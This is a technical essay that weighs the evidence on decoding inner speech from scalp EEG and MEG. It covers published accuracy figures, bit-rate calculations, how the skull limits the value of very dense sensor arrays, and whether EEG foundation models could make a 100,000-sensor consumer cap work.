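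The cross looked the same for every word, so a decoder could not identify the word from what the volunteer saw. Letting him choose the word also brought the task closer to ordinary thinking. Electrodes on the jaw checked for small mouth movements.

Three men took part in this version. One, Csaky himself, wore a 64-electrode EEG cap for ten sessions of just under an hour, about nine hours in all, and thought the words more than 13,000 times. The other two did only one or two sessions each, so the EEG result is based mostly on his data.

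Csaky tested his decoders by five-fold cross-validation. He split each session's trials into five parts and tested the decoder on each part in turn after training it on the other four. The decoder's input was how strongly the signals from each pair of electrodes rose and fell together during one second of thinking. For the self-chosen words, accuracy passed 25% in only three of the ten sessions, and no session was significantly better than chance after correction for running ten tests. The words he repeated on instruction gave no better results. The MEG recordings, one session from each man, were no better either, with accuracy never above 24%.

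He then trained a single decoder on the three best sessions, using all four repetitions of a word together, and reached 33% accuracy. He warns that this may be inflated, because he chose those sessions for their high scores and had already tried many methods on the same data. The same approach gave 23.2% on all ten sessions. If the three best sessions had stayed at 33%, the other seven would have averaged 19%, which is no better than guessing. On a simple count, 23.2% of roughly 1,600 attempts is more than luck would usually give, but such a small excess is hard to interpret because he tried so many methods.

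Csaky tried neural networks and several simpler classifiers, aligned the trials in time, changed the reference electrodes, and included faster brain rhythms, up to 100 cycles a second. None of it helped. He suspects the task was part of the problem, since repeating a single word on cue may differ a lot from thinking in sentences. That objection is fair, and it would apply to most other experiments on inner speech.

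### Ten decoders on three public datasets

One laboratory's failure could be due to its decoder. To test this, Suva, Sajin and colleagues ran one model with the same settings on three public collections of EEG recordings (*Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora*, 2026).

In the first collection, Thinking Out Loud, ten people wore 128 electrodes and imagined saying the Spanish words for up, down, left and right, for a total of about 200 repetitions per person. The other two collections, BISpeech and SyncSpeech, have four and three people. Each person wore 64 electrodes and imagined eight words 40 times each. Four of the words were social (such as "child" and "father") and four were numbers. The decoder received 2.5 seconds of EEG per repetition, which adds up to 8 to 13 minutes of inner speech per person and about three hours for all 17 people.

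Suva and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each person and used five-fold cross-validation. Using the electrode signals alone, the decoders identified the correct direction out of four 37.6% of the time (chance is 25%). They identified the correct word out of eight 20.6% of the time in BISpeech and 24.5% in SyncSpeech (chance is 12.5%). The paper's headline figures are slightly higher for the directions (39.5%) and SyncSpeech (25.5%) because the team also decoded estimated activity in 20 language areas of the cortex and kept the better of the two scores for each person.

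Suva and colleagues then compared ten decoders of very different designs, with between about 4,000 and 25 million adjustable parameters. Nearly all scored between 32 and 38% on the four directions and between 17 and 27% on the eight words. The largest, which other researchers had already trained on a big collection of EEG, did no better than the small ones. Suva's team concludes that weak signals and too little data in the recordings limit the accuracy, and that a more advanced model would improve it little. If so, Sabi can't rely on its model alone to make up for a poor signal.

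However, these scores are probably too high. A neural network goes through its training data many times, and its accuracy on the test trials changes with each pass. For every test, the team reported the highest accuracy from any pass. They acknowledge that this biases the results upwards, but they say it is standard for these datasets and kept it so that their figures could be compared with earlier ones.

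The bias could be large because each test in Thinking Out Loud has only about 40 trials. A decoder that guessed would average 25%, but its score would vary between tests with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The best of ten independent guessing runs would average about 35%. Successive training passes resemble each other, so the real inflation is hard to estimate, but it could account for much of the gap between 25% and 37.6%. It might also help explain why ten such different decoders agree so well, since it would have raised all their scores.

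The SyncSpeech score of 24.5% is harder to attribute to chance, because random guessing would score that high only about once in several hundred runs. But it comes from three people, and Suva and colleagues call it a first indication. They also say that accuracy on all three datasets is well below what a command interface would need to work unsupervised.

### The highest reported scores

Some EEG studies have reported much better results with small vocabularies. Suva and colleagues list several:

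- The winning entry in a 2020 BCI competition identified 82.6% of imagined words from a set of five.
- Milyani and Attar, in *Deep learning for inner speech recognition* (2025), reached 82.4% on the eight words of BISpeech, and tested the decoder on people whose data it had not been trained on.
- Abdalla and colleagues (2025) reported 96 to 99% on four-word sets from the same recordings when they trained and tested on the same person.
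- Nguyen and colleagues (2018) reached 95% with two words and 70% with three, in their best individual participants.

Researchers who are optimistic about EEG have reasonable grounds to expect newer methods to do better. Milyani and Attar point out that deep learning finds useful features in raw signals automatically, while older methods depended on features that researchers devised. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026) says that recent neural networks have reached significant levels of discrimination on EEG recorded during inner speech.

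*Rethinking the Methods and Algorithms for Inner Speech Decoding* (2022) argues that a vocabulary of a few words is enough for simple commands to a smart home or a health-care device. A cap that recognised five commands correctly 80% of the time could be useful to someone who can't move, even though it couldn't write a sentence.

Suva and colleagues reject the BISpeech figures of Milyani and Attar and of Abdalla and colleagues. Both figures are more than 50 points above every other EEG result on those recordings, and Suva and colleagues attribute them to overfitting or to information from the test trials leaking into the training. An unusually high score is suspicious but doesn't prove an error. Milyani and Attar's results for EEGNet, a small standard network, are a stronger reason for doubt, though Suva and colleagues don't compare them with their own. EEGNet scored about 36% in Milyani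 and Attar's test on people it had never seen. In Suva and colleagues' test, it scored 18.6% on the same eight words, even though it had trained on the same person each time and the score came from its best training pass. Decoders normally do worse on people they haven't trained on, so something in Milyani and Attar's procedure seems to have raised both EEGNet's score and their main one.

The competition result is the best reason to think that the Oxford result may understate how well inner speech can be read from scalp EEG. Suva and colleagues set it aside because a score on a competition's test set isn't comparable with cross-validated scores, but that is not an objection to the score itself. The score could still be due to something other than inner speech, for example if the test and training trials came from the same sessions and shared some slow change in the signal.

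More typical results are modest. Csaky cites a study by Cooney and colleagues in which 15 people imagined six Spanish words. The best network told the two words in a pair apart 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why it is easier to detect a word on a screen

After failing with inner speech, the Oxford team ran a second version of the experiment with silent reading only. Three men, two of them from the first version, each read the five words 1,250 times per session, in random order, under EEG and three kinds of MEG. Most of the evidence for the 30 to 40% comes from this second version.

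To find out what the decoder relied on, Csaky scrambled the data from a few neighbouring sensors, or from a tenth of a second at a time, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell most when the scrambled data came from sensors over the visual cortex, at the back of the head. In the man whose results were clearest, it fell most when the data came from about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, when the brain is still processing the word's shape. Each word looked the same every time, so the decoder may have recognised little more than the difference between a short word like "pain" and a long one like "thirsty".

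None of this helps someone who is only thinking. If she thinks "I will be ten minutes late" while looking out of a window, her visual cortex isn't responding to any letters.

In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, which the company nubrain published in August 2026, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain tried to reduce the influence of word shape. One volunteer wore 19 dry electrodes while reading Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for almost 49 hours. The font, size, colour and letter spacing changed at random with each of the 240,141 words.

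The decoder converted the EEG for each word into a list of numbers and looked for the closest match among a language model's numerical representations of words, rather than choosing from a small set of words. The researchers trained it on about 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, which contained different passages. For each test word, the decoder ranked the words from 512 moments of reading, and the researchers counted a success if the right one was in the top ten. They then subtracted the success rate for shuffled EEG, so a score of zero meant chance.

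When all the candidates came from the same part of a story, the average gain over chance was 6.7 percentage points. Out of 100 words, the EEG put about seven more into a list of ten candidates than chance would have. All 576 versions of the decoder in the team's main experiment scored above chance. The team describes the values as upper limits because it had no separate test set and reported each version at its best training pass. The signal is small but very probably real, since the versions scored within 0.2 points of chance before training.

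Two further results bear on inner speech. When the researchers removed the four electrodes over visual areas, the gain fell by about a third, from 9.2 to 6.3 points. The rest of the gain could come partly from the meaning or sound of the words, although visual activity also spreads to the other electrodes. When they randomly shifted the time window by up to a tenth of a second during training, the gain fell from 8.4 to 5.1 points, so the decoder evidently needs fairly precise timing for the start of each word.

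Nobody knows exactly when inner speech occurs. Marquardt and colleagues give the example of a volunteer who truthfully reports having thought "I like bananas" but can't say whether the thought came 400 or 1,500 milliseconds before the report. If the experimenter tells him what to think and when, the timing is more precise, but the recording then includes his response to the instruction. The team therefore treats reading as a substitute that can supply many hours of labelled data. The gain roughly doubled when they used all the recordings instead of a tenth of them, with no sign of levelling off.

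A decoder trained on reading might learn something about inner speech, because Kunz and colleagues found similar patterns for read and imagined words in recordings from implants. Nubrain has not yet tested this with EEG, and the Oxford team had no inner-speech signal to transfer to. In a much larger study, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues decoded words from the EEG and MEG of 723 people, but these participants were also reading or listening.

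### Ten digits in a magnetic scanner

*MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents its recordings as the first standard test set for inner speech. The study used MEG rather than EEG, but it has a clear positive result and separates training and test data more strictly than the other studies of inner speech. One man imagined saying the digits zero to nine in 12,000 trials of 1.5 seconds, five hours in total. The researchers trained a simple neural network on the first ten runs, used the eleventh to choose its size, and tested it on the twelfth. It correctly identified 22.6% of the digits, compared with 10% expected by chance.

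Keeping whole runs apart makes it much harder for the network to exploit slow drift in the signal. The network scored higher against the correct answers than against any of 100,000 random reshufflings of them.

However, the man was reading each digit while he imagined saying it. The digit stayed on the screen for three-quarters of a second, and he imagined saying it three times in that period. The activity most important to the network came at about 242 milliseconds, which Kwon and colleagues associate with recognising a word. Earlier activity at 100 and 170 milliseconds, which they associate with vision, also contributed. Later activity, between 300 and 600 milliseconds, may reflect the imagined sound. But someone who read the digits without imagining anything might produce much of the same pattern, and the experiment has no such condition for comparison. Csaky argues in a thesis that tasks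 of this kind should not count as pure inner speech.

Marquardt and colleagues have a similar objection to an older MEG study by Dash and colleagues, which reported up to 93% accuracy for five imagined phrases. The volunteers imagined each phrase immediately after perceiving it, so the recording may still have contained their response to perceiving it.

### How much text a given accuracy is worth

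Accuracy alone is a poor guide to typing speed, because 40% means something different with two words than with 50. BCI researchers often convert it into bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If a decoder chooses among N equally likely words and is right with probability P, each choice conveys

B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(N − 1)).

The first term is the information a perfect decoder would convey, which for five words is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. The other two terms are negative and account for the uncertainty that errors leave. At 20% accuracy they cancel the first term, so the result is zero.

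At 24% accuracy, the formula gives 2.322 − 0.494 − 1.821, or about 0.007 bits per word. At 40%, the upper end of the Oxford result for reading, it gives 2.322 − 0.529 − 1.642, or about 0.15 bits per word. The table applies the formula to the results above. For the three public datasets, it uses the scores from electrode signals alone.

| Test | Choices | Chance level | Accuracy | Bits per choice |
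|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speech, ten Oxford EEG sessions | 5 | 20% | 23.2% | 0.004 |
| Inner speech, BISpeech (EEG) | 8 | 12.5% | 20.6% | 0.04 |
| Inner speech, Thinking Out Loud (EEG) | 4 | 25% | 37.6% | 0.06 |
| Inner speech, SyncSpeech (EEG) | 8 | 12.5% | 24.5% | 0.08 |
| Imagined digits in view, MegNIST (MEG) | 10 | 10% | 22.6% | 0.10 |
| Silent reading, top of the Oxford range | 5 | 20% | 40% | 0.15 |
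| Imagined words, 2020 competition winner (EEG) | 5 | 20% | 82.6% | 1.3 |

Decoding unrestricted English text takes several bits of information per word, even when a language model uses the earlier words to predict the next one. If it takes five bits, equivalent to picking one of 32 equally likely words, Sabi's cap would have to extract 150 bits a minute from the brain to reach its target of 30 words a minute. At that pace, a decoder that chooses among five words with 24% accuracy would supply 0.2 bits a minute, and one with 40% accuracy would supply 4.5.

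The wearer could repeat herself to make up the difference, as the flash speller does with its 15 rounds. At 40% accuracy, she would have to think roughly 33 words, taking a little over a minute, to convey the information in one word. At 24%, she would need more than 700 words, or 24 minutes. A flash speller that takes 28.8 seconds per character with 90% accuracy conveys about 9 bits a minute.

The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely and ignores the decoder's confidence in each answer. A language model could use that confidence, or a pattern of errors such as often confusing "hungry" with "thirsty" but never with "help", so the true rate may be somewhat higher. A five-word test also can't show more than 2.32 bits per word, so a decoder with a large vocabulary might convey more per word than any figure in the table. But getting from 0.007 bits to five would take an increase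 of about 700 times.

### What the failures say about a denser cap

Csaky's EEG cap had 64 electrodes, and the three public datasets come from caps with 64 or 128. Sabi has announced a cap with 70,000 to 100,000 sensors, and nobody has published a test of a device like that.

The Oxford result shows that the equipment and methods could detect words in principle, because EEG picked up the same words when the men read them. It also makes a strong, widespread signal of inner speech unlikely, at least in Csaky. He thought self-chosen words about 640 times per session, enough to easily distinguish a decoder with a true accuracy of 30% from guessing. A weak signal could have been missed. For instance, a five-word decoder with 22% accuracy would be hard to tell from chance in one session, but it would convey only about 0.002 bits per word.

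A failure with 64 electrodes can't show that the information is absent from the scalp, because the electrodes are a few centimetres apart. If the voltage patterns for "pain" and "tired" differed only over a few millimetres, the cap would miss the difference. A denser cap might record it, unless the skull had already blurred it. The failure with MEG counts somewhat against this explanation, since the scanner had 306 sensors and the skull hardly distorts magnetic fields, but the evidence is weak because each person had only one session.

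Inconsistent timing could also have made decoding harder. If Csaky began a word 100 milliseconds after one cross and 400 after the next, the responses would be smeared for a decoder that relies on a fixed sequence of activity. His main EEG method depended less on exact timing because it summarised the whole second, but such a summary loses brief differences between words. Adding sensors would only record the same variable response at more points on the head. To deal with the timing, Sabi would need a model that can detect when each word began, or a wearer who marks the moment.

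## Whether 100,000 sensors capture more than a few hundred

Moving EEG electrodes from 28 millimetres apart to 14 makes it somewhat easier to tell from a recording what a person is looking at. About 265 electrodes would cover a head at the closer spacing. Sabi's 100,000 would be less than a millimetre apart, so neighbouring sensors should pick up almost exactly the same brain activity, because the skull blurs it. The extra sensors could still help with noise and poor contact through hair.

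### How the skull blurs the signal

Current from the cortex has to cross a layer of fluid, the skull and the scalp to reach a sensor. *Sampling theory for spatial field sensing* (Iivanainen, Mäkinen and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer model of the head in which the fluid conducts about five times as well as brain tissue and the skull conducts one-fiftieth as well. Current therefore spreads sideways through the fluid, and the part that leaks through the skull comes out over a wide area of scalp.

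The finer a voltage pattern on the cortex, the faster it fades with distance. If the voltage alternates between positive and negative in narrow stripes, a sensor a centimetre away is almost equally far from several stripes of each sign, so their effects nearly cancel, whereas with wide stripes the nearest one dominates.

For flat layers that all conduct equally well, the share of the amplitude that reaches the sensor is

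exp(−2πd/λ),

where d is the depth of the source and λ is the width of one cycle of the pattern, meaning one positive and one negative stripe. At a depth of 12 millimetres, a pattern with a 5-centimetre cycle keeps exp(−1.51), or 22%, of its amplitude. A pattern with a 1-centimetre cycle keeps exp(−7.54), or 0.05%. If both measured 100 microvolts on the cortex, they would arrive at 22 and 0.05 microvolts, and the skull's poor conductivity would reduce both further.

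Sensors can resolve a pattern only if there are at least two per cycle. The table applies this rule and the formula to a square grid of sensors on a head-sized hemisphere with an area of about 520 square centimetres.

| Distance between sensors | Sensors needed | Finest cycle they can resolve | Amplitude left at the scalp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 mm | 66 | 56 mm | 26% |
| 14 mm | 265 | 28 mm | 7% |
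| 8.6 mm | 700 | 17 mm | 1.2% |
| 5 mm | 2,100 | 10 mm | 0.05% |
| 0.72 mm | 100,000 | 1.4 mm | about 2 × 10⁻²¹% |

Going from 66 sensors to a few hundred adds faint but measurable patterns. Beyond about 2,000, the additional patterns quickly become too weak for any sensor to detect, however many are used.

### How close is close enough

Researchers disagree about how many sensors are useful. Iivanainen's team simulated brain sources and split each one's scalp pattern into components, from coarse to fine, much as a sound can be split into tones. In a model where the whole head conducted equally well, it took 300 to 350 components to capture 99% of the energy in the patterns from shallow sources. When the model included the fluid and skull, fewer than about 90 were enough. For sources along the folds of the cortex, the figure was about 110, which corresponds to electrodes 2.6 centimetres apart.

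That agrees with a common rule of about 100 electrodes spaced 30 millimetres apart, which *Normative brain mapping using scalp EEG and potential clinical application* (2023) cites as one view of the minimum. Iivanainen and colleagues list other estimates of the spacing, from 50–59 millimetres down to 5–8. The smallest spacing applies only if the fine patterns contain useful information stronger than the noise, and they point out that the study behind it gave no evidence of this.

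The missing 1% of the energy could still matter. In *Very high density EEG elucidates spatiotemporal aspects of early visual processing*, Robinson, Venkatesh and colleagues (2017) argue that the usual electrode spacing is enough to reconstruct the voltage on the scalp, but that telling two similar patterns apart may depend on faint, fine detail. The patterns for "ten" and "tin" could be that similar. The team also cites a theoretical estimate, by two of its members, that electrodes less than 5 millimetres apart would still add information. A cap with 5-millimetre spacing needs about 2,000 sensors, a fiftieth of Sabi's 100,000.

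### Measured gains from closer electrodes

Robinson and colleagues tested their argument on 16 people who wore 128 electrodes over the back of the head, 14 millimetres apart. The volunteers looked at flickering chequerboards with coarse, medium or fine squares, shown on the left or right, and a decoder had to identify which of the six they were seeing. The researchers ran the decoder on all 128 electrodes and then on four subsets of the same recordings, each with electrodes 28 millimetres apart. In the main comparison, the decoder was 3 to 6% more accurate with the full set than with the subsets.

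The full set also had four times as many electrodes, so it could have performed better by averaging out noise. Robinson's team rejects this explanation because the gain was greatest for the finest chequerboards, while lower noise should have helped with all six equally. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since lower noise can help more with a faint response than with a strong one.

A more recent study, *A High-Speed Visual BCI* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2026), had a harder task and a faster decoder. Fifteen people looked at a screen of 40 squares that flickered at different rates. Each square contained five small crosses, which made 200 targets. The decoder had to identify which cross the person was looking at, using 66 electrodes about 1.5 centimetres apart, or fewer electrodes spaced more widely. An earlier version of the paper, *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual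 Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), reports that accuracy after half a second of flicker was 70.8% with nine electrodes, 81.4% with 21, 84.3% with 32 and 87.0% with 66.

Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of electrodes from nine to 21, which covered more of the head. Going from 21 to 66 added less than six points, and the gain depended on the task. After half a second, 66 electrodes were only 0.12 points better than 21 at recognising which square the person was looking at, because each square had its own rhythm. They were 5.65 points better at finding the cross within the square, whose position changes where on the scalp the response appears.

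In an easier version with 80 targets, accuracy peaked at 52 electrodes and fell slightly when the team used all 66. With 200 targets, it peaked at 60. Ming and colleagues infer that harder tasks need denser electrodes, and decoding a large vocabulary of thought words would certainly be harder.

In live tests the system averaged 473 bits a minute, about three times what Sabi would need for 30 words a minute at five bits per word. So scalp EEG can carry information fast enough for typing. But these bits came from strong visual responses to flicker with exactly known timing, and the computer told participants which cross to look at next. Participants also wore gel electrodes and rested their heads on a support.

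Neither experiment involved words, but Robinson's team describes an earlier one by Petrov and colleagues that did. Data from a small, very dense grid distinguished whether a person was seeing a word or a non-word better than data from electrodes at ordinary spacing. The grid had only 16 electrodes, so the improvement may have come from where it was placed rather than from its density.

Even when electrodes sit directly on the surface of the brain, with no skull in the way, results are mixed on whether placing them closer together improves speech decoding. In *A neural speech decoding framework leveraging deep learning and speech synthesis*, five patients had extra electrodes added between those of an ordinary grid with 1-centimetre spacing. For four of the five, the extra electrodes did not significantly improve decoding. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding*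 reports that arrays with electrodes 1.3 to 1.7 millimetres apart did improve it.

The second result suggests that the cortex produces speech patterns a few millimetres wide. This doesn't help a cap much, because by the flat-layer formula, about a hundred-billionth of the strength of a pattern with a 3-millimetre cycle would reach the scalp.

For movement, *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* found the best accuracy at 64 electrodes per square centimetre of brain surface, though the gains shrank as density rose. Sabi's cap would have about 190 sensors per square centimetre, but they would sit outside the skull.

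### What averaging removes

Even if neighbouring sensors record the same brain activity, averaging them reduces the noise that each one produces on its own, such as the hiss of its amplifier. With N sensors, that noise falls by a factor of √N. Averaging does nothing to activity that all the sensors share. If each sensor adds noise of size s to a shared background of size b, the average contains

√(b² + s²/N).

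If neighboring sensors all pick up the same 10 microvolts of background and each adds 2 microvolts of its own noise, a single sensor has 10.2 microvolts of unwanted signal. Sabi's cap would have about 1,500 sensors in the space of each electrode on a 64-electrode cap. Averaging all 1,500 would nearly eliminate the sensor noise but reduce the total by only 2%, to 10.0 microvolts.

Most of the background is activity from the rest of the brain. In one simulation, Iivanainen and colleagues put the signal in a patch of motor cortex about 3 centimetres across. With only sensor noise, the signal had ten times the power of the noise at the best point on the scalp. When they added activity from the rest of the brain, the signal had only half the power of the noise.

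Software can remove some of this background by subtracting one sensor's signal from another's. Activity that reaches two neighbouring sensors equally cancels out, leaving the local differences. In the simulation, the best weighted combination of signals from across the scalp still had a ratio of 22 with the background present. Combining signals this way works only where the background and the wanted signal form different patterns on the scalp, and blurring makes those patterns more alike.

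Some electrodes have the subtraction built in. Each consists of a disc inside two rings, and the electronics compare the three voltages. *Overt and Covert Speech-State Classification from Tripolar Concentric Ring Electrode EEG* (Memon, Anderson and Memon, 2026) tested 4-millimetre and 10-millimetre versions on 16 people who named pictures aloud or silently. The aim was to distinguish speaking from silent naming, which is much easier than identifying the word someone is thinking.

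Small sensors also tend to be noisier. The electrical resistance between an electrode and the skin produces a random voltage proportional to the square root of that resistance. If a contact with a hundredth of the area has a hundred times the resistance, it is ten times as noisy. Averaging a hundred of these small contacts divides the noise by ten, which only brings it down to the noise of one large contact.

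The √N gain is partly illusory if the sensors have to shrink to fit. Iivanainen's team similarly objects that dense-EEG studies favouring more electrodes generally assume the noise doesn't depend on how many there are. The team adds that larger electrodes or better contacts might bring the same benefit.

### Fitting 100,000 sensors on a head

A company profile gave the footprint of Sabi's sensors as 1 millimetre. If that means a square 1 millimetre wide, 100,000 of them would cover 1,000 square centimetres, nearly twice the area of the 520-square-centimetre hemisphere, even without gaps for wiring or cameras. Even 70,000 sensors, the lower figure, would cover 700 square centimetres. New Atlas describes each sensor as smaller than a lentil, which doesn't settle whether they would fit, since 100,000 squares 5 millimetres wide would cover 2.5 square metres.

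The cap could hold 100,000 sensors if "sensor" means something smaller. If each were a square half a millimetre wide, together they would cover 250 square centimetres, just under half the hemisphere. Sabi could also be counting thin pins that reach between the hairs, with many pins wired to one amplifier. With 100 pins per amplifier, 100,000 pins would provide 1,000 separate signals.

The sensors could also be microscopic contacts on a few chips. Columbia University's BISC implant, a flexible chip 12 millimetres square that rests on the surface of the brain, has 65,536 electrodes in half a square centimetre. Two such chips would have more than 100,000 contacts but would record from only two spots on the head. According to Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025), the implant uses a manufacturing process from TSMC, the company that Sabi says made its own chip. Packing that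 many contacts onto silicon is therefore realistic, but the implant doesn't show how to spread them over a head.

The densest comparable scalp grids are far coarser than Sabi's cap. *Mapping of the central sulcus using non-invasive ultra-high-density brain recordings* describes electrodes 5.9 millimetres wide and 8.6 millimetres apart, on flexible circuit boards. The full layout has 1,024 positions, and the study used 256 of them.

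BISC also shows how a device can have many electrodes without recording from all of them at once. Recording from all 65,536 electrodes at the sampling rate it uses for 1,024 channels would produce about 5.6 gigabits a second, but its radio link carries 108 megabits a second. According to *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025), the user instead selects either 256 electrodes, which the chip reads 33,900 times a second, or 1,024, which it reads 8,475 times a second. The team has tested the implant in pigs and monkeys.

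EEG can be sampled much more slowly. At 250 readings a second each, 100,000 sensors would take about three times as many readings per second as BISC does, which is demanding but not absurd for a device worn outside the skull.

In BISC, though, recording from more electrodes doesn't reduce the noise, even after averaging. Each amplifier circuit serves a block of four electrodes. The noise is 7.68 microvolts when the circuit records from one electrode, and 16.51 microvolts per channel when it takes turns among all four. Averaging those four channels gives 8.26 microvolts, slightly worse than recording from one electrode. Much of this noise is at frequencies that EEG doesn't use, so a scalp sensor could be quieter, but Sabi's designers face the same choice between more channels and less noisy ones.

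### Sensors that do not touch the scalp

In October Sabi said its cap would read through hair without touching the skin. A sensor can do this by acting as one plate of a capacitor, with the scalp as the other. When the scalp voltage changes, charge shifts on the sensor's plate, and an amplifier detects the shift without current having to flow through the hair.

The coupling strength is proportional to the area of the plate divided by the width of the gap. A plate 1 millimetre square, 1 millimetre from the scalp, has a capacitance of about 0.009 picofarads if the gap is mostly air. The amplifier's own capacitance weakens the signal. If it is 1 picofarad, less than 1% of the scalp voltage gets through, so a 10-microvolt brain signal arrives as 0.09 microvolts. With a plate 1 centimetre square, 47% gets through.

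Good circuit design can cancel much of the amplifier's capacitance, but a tiny plate still starts with much weaker coupling than a large one. Large sensors read better through hair, but 100,000 sensors only fit in the cap if they are very small. A designer could connect a hundred small plates to recover the coupling of a large one, but the cap would then have a hundredth as many sensors.

Movement is probably the harder problem. A cap that rubs against hair builds up static electricity. If static puts 1 volt across the gap and the gap widens by 1%, the voltage changes by 10 millivolts, a thousand times a 10-microvolt brain signal. Filters can remove slow drifts, but nodding and chewing are fast enough to overlap with brain rhythms. Averaging helps little because a shift of the cap moves hundreds of sensors together.

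Physics World's *Tiny sensor creates a stable, wearable brain–computer interface* describes a microscale brain sensor that let people control devices even during intense motion. Movement is a harder problem for a sensor held above the hair by a baseball cap.

Wet electrodes avoid the gap but can't be packed very closely, because the gel of neighbouring electrodes may touch, and then both record the same voltage. *Individual finger movement decoding using a novel ultra-high-density electroencephalography-based brain-computer interface system* proposes a medical adhesive with a separate hole for the gel at each electrode. That is practical in a laboratory, but people wouldn't tolerate it in a hat.

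### What a designer could do with too many sensors

Sabi's designers have a good answer to much of this, which is that the cap's 100,000 sensors can be useful without picking up 100,000 different signals. Hair lies differently under each part of the cap, but if each patch of scalp has 1,500 sensors above it, some will probably be close to the skin, and the electronics can use those and ignore the rest.

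The experiment by Ming and colleagues gives this some support. They picked the most useful combination of 11 to 21 electrodes from the dense cap, and it beat the best combination of the same size from the 64-electrode cap. The comparison is slightly biased towards the dense cap, because that cap offered more combinations to choose from and the team chose among them using the same accuracy scores they reported.

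Sabi could also concentrate its sensors over the brain areas involved in speech. In simulations, Iivanainen and colleagues found that a dense grid over a small region gathered more information than evenly spaced sensors over a larger area, especially when the recording included background brain activity.

The chip could then combine the sensors' readings before sending them. At 250 readings a second and 16 bits per reading, the cap's Bluetooth link has room for at most 500 channels. If about 110 components hold 99% of the pattern of any source in the cortex, 500 well-chosen combinations of the 100,000 sensors would lose very little. The chip would have to find those combinations for each wearer and adjust them whenever the cap moved.

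If all this worked, the cap would record about as well as a gel cap with a few hundred electrodes. That would be a considerable achievement for something people can put on like any other hat. But the 100,000 sensors would only have made up for the lack of gel, so a decoder that can't identify words in a good gel recording would be no more likely to identify them in a recording from this cap.

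## Whether more recordings can make one model work for everyone

Pretraining on large collections of EEG makes decoders more accurate on most of the tasks researchers have tested. When people look at pictures, a model trained on other people can cut a new user's calibration from hours to about 15 minutes. But the best evidence comes from tasks other than inner speech, and accuracy grows slowly with the amount of data. Sabi reportedly has 100,000 hours of recordings but hasn't said what its volunteers were doing during them. This matters because inner speech leaves no outward record that could be used to label the data.

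### Why a decoder fails on another head

The pattern of voltages that a decoder learns for a word depends on the head as well as on the word.

The cortex is folded, and the folds differ from person to person. Alljoined's *Toward accessible, real-time brain decoding* (2026), a blog post by a San Francisco startup, gives this as one reason why developers have had to train a new decoder for each user. Pyramidal cells stand at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so the direction of their current depends on where in a fold they lie. In a simple model without a skull, a small patch of cortex produces a voltage at the sensor proportional to

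cos θ / r²,

where r is the distance to the sensor and θ is the angle between the current and the line to the sensor. Suppose that the patch that responds to the word "late" has an angle of 30° in one person and 120° in another. The cosines are 0.87 and −0.5, so the same brain activity makes the voltage rise in the first person and fall, by a little over half as much, in the second.

The same person's signals also change from day to day. If the cap sits a centimetre further forward than it did the day before, every sensor is above a slightly different piece of cortex. Fatigue strengthens slow brain rhythms too, and these can be many times larger than the response to a word.

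Calibration handles these differences by recording the wearer again. Sabi has promised that wearers won't need to recalibrate daily, so it has two options. Its model could learn to ignore the differences, or the cap could keep adjusting itself by treating each sentence the wearer accepts as a correct label. The second option only works if the cap is already right most of the time, because any mistakes the wearer overlooks would also become training data.

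Pooling recordings from many people doesn't by itself remove the differences between them. Csaky trained a shared network on magnetic brain recordings of 15 people looking at 118 images, and gave it ten adjustable numbers to represent each person. This helped people whose recordings were hard to decode. For people with good recordings, the shared network usually did worse than a decoder of their own, until he trained it further on each person separately.

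### How a brain foundation model is built

Training usually starts with EEG recordings that need no labels. Software cuts each sensor's signal into short pieces, so ten seconds from 64 sensors becomes 640 one-second pieces. It hides some of these, perhaps half, and a neural network predicts them from the rest. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the real signal, and repeats this over thousands of hours of EEG. To predict the hidden pieces well, the network has to learn how brain rhythms continue, how neighbouring sensors relate to each other and what a blink looks like.

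To adapt the network to a task, the developers then replace its last stage with a small one that outputs a label, such as one of five words, and train it on recordings for which they know the right answer. They can freeze the rest of the network and train only the new stage, so that everyone shares one model. Or they can adjust everything, which is called full fine-tuning. This starts from the shared model but produces a separate version for each user or task.

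Predicting hidden segments has a drawback for inner speech, because the error depends mostly on the largest parts of the signal. If a thought word contributes 0.1 microvolts to a recording of 10 microvolts, it accounts for (0.1/10)², or 0.01%, of the signal's power. A network could predict the hidden segments almost perfectly without learning anything about the word. It would then have to learn nearly everything about the words from labelled examples.

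### Foundation models against small ones

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 EEG foundation models with 25 models built for particular tasks. The 57 tests included recognising sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements, but not inner speech. Foundation models did better on most of the tests.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team trained ten foundation models twice on each task, once from their pretrained state and once from random starting values. Pretraining added an average of 8.2 percentage points when the models had all the labelled data for a task, but only 0.4 points when they had 2% of it. The smaller gain is a drawback for a consumer product, because buyers will not want to supply much labelled data.

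Chen and colleagues also pretrained one model, REVE-base, on amounts of EEG from 600 to 30,000 hours. The fifty-fold increase, about 5.6 doublings, raised the average score by 6.7 points when the labelled training data and the test data came from the same people, and by 4.2 points when they came from different people. Each doubling therefore added roughly 1.2 points for the same people and 0.75 for different people. If that trend continued, going from 30,000 hours to Sabi's 100,000 would add another 2.1 points for the same people and 1.3 for different people.

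These are averages over tasks that EEG already handles fairly well, so the gain for inner speech could be larger or smaller. But the Oxford team's decoder did little better than chance on words people only thought, and a few more points of accuracy would not make it usable for typing.

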